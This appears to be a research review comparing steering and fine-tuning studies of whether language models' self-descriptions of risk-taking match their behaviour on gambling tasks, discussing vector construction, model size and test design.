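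Trait directions give better evidence of a faulty report, because steering with them made the models describe themselves as bolder but changed neither gambling task. This is an example of the problem in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, where an intervention changes a report without going through the state that the report describes. The surrounding prompt can also influence a report while the intervention stays fixed, and *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* recommends testing for this. In the steering study, giving the model an unrelated role, such as a makeup artist or a software developer, altered the effect on the Big Five score more than changing the layers or the method of making the vector.

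The study compares what models report with how they are disposed to act. None of this measures whether a model uses a self-fact, because turning over many cards shows only a disposition. A model could fail to connect its reports with its dispositions and still use other facts about itself, such as its uncertainty about an answer.

### Why fine-tuning gave a different result

Fine-tuning experiments on the same trait suggest the opposite. Bozoukov and colleagues found that a single vector was enough to make a model call itself risk-seeking, but their tables include scores only for self-descriptions, not for gambles. *Interim research report mechanisms of awareness* is the better comparison because it measures both in Gemma 3 12B.

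Researchers fine-tuned a language model on 288 choices between a safe and a risky option, such as posting a meme that will certainly get 100 likes or one that could get 1,000 or none. A vector trained directly on these choices predicted new ones better than an adapter on the same layer. When the researchers extracted a vector from the adapter and added it at different layers, it affected choices and self-descriptions at roughly the same layers. Rewording the self-description questions to remove "you" made little difference. Both findings fit a disposition alone better than a separate mechanism for self-knowledge, though each set contained only ten questions.

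| | Fine-tuning experiment | Steering study |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 3 12B | Four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters |
| Source of the vector | Correct answers to many kinds of gamble | Instructions, descriptions, or the model's own choices in one game |
| How the researchers made it | Training it to produce the correct choices, or extracting it from an adapter | Mostly subtracting one set of average activations from another |
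| Behaviour tested | Choosing option A or B | Giving a number of cards or pumps |
| Self-description | Direct questions about risk | Questionnaires about personality or risky activities |

The two studies had no model in common, which could explain the difference. The questions probably matter more, because a direct question about risk is much like another gamble, unlike a question about being talkative. The fine-tuning vector also had to work for likes, money and other rewards, with the risky option sometimes labelled A and sometimes B, so it couldn't succeed by favouring large numbers or one letter. An own-choice vector only had to capture what differed between card games in which the model would turn over many cards and those in which it would turn over few. That difference could include how favourable the cards were.

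How the vector is made may also matter. Training can find any direction that produces the desired choices, whereas subtracting averages finds an existing difference, whether or not it controls the choices. In Gemma, the trained and extracted vectors both encouraged safe choices, but their similarity was only about 0.5.

Researchers could separate these explanations by training a steering vector on the 288 gambles in Llama-3.1-8B, then testing it on the card task, the balloon task and both questionnaires. If the vector changed the results of all four, the model would have a general mechanism for controlling risk-taking that the steering study's methods missed. If it changed only A-or-B choices and answers to direct questions about risk, the earlier agreement would be due more to similarity between the questions than to a general disposition.

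Training may also create a link between choices and reports that was previously missing. Atkinson and colleagues compared adapters that produced accurate reports with adapters that produced inaccurate ones. The accurate adapters contributed most to both choices and reports at layer 38, while the inaccurate ones contributed most to reports at layer 38 but to choices at layer 49. The researchers then switched on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task and measured how much of its effect on the other task returned. The accurate adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect.

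In those models, whether choices and reports used the same parts depended on training, even when the choices were equally good. One account could therefore be right about a model early in training and another about the same model later. This would explain why fine-tuning can connect a model's self-description to its gambles, although steering shows little connection between them in ordinary chat models.

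### One trait in small models

The steering study covers only risk-taking, which may be an unusually difficult trait. In a large study of people, self-reports of risk-taking agreed across questionnaires, but scores on gambling tasks correlated only weakly with the self-reports and with each other. Steering might give a different result for honesty about confidence, since Kocielnik and colleagues' earlier questionnaires did predict behaviour across separate conversations for that trait.

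Model size is a larger concern. Among the Qwen3 models that Atkinson and colleagues trained on all layers, only the largest learned to report its preferences accurately. When they repeated the training on two sizes of Gemma 4, only the larger model, with 31 billion parameters, produced strong self-reports. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters may therefore be too small to show a connection that exists in larger ones. Researchers outside the leading labs can't run the same test on the strongest models, because steering requires access to a model's activations.

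The gambling tasks also measure only single decisions, whereas a model working as an agent might take a small risk, see the result and adjust. In the balloon task, the models put only about 4% of their probability on valid answers, so the scores reflect a small part of what the models were likely to write.
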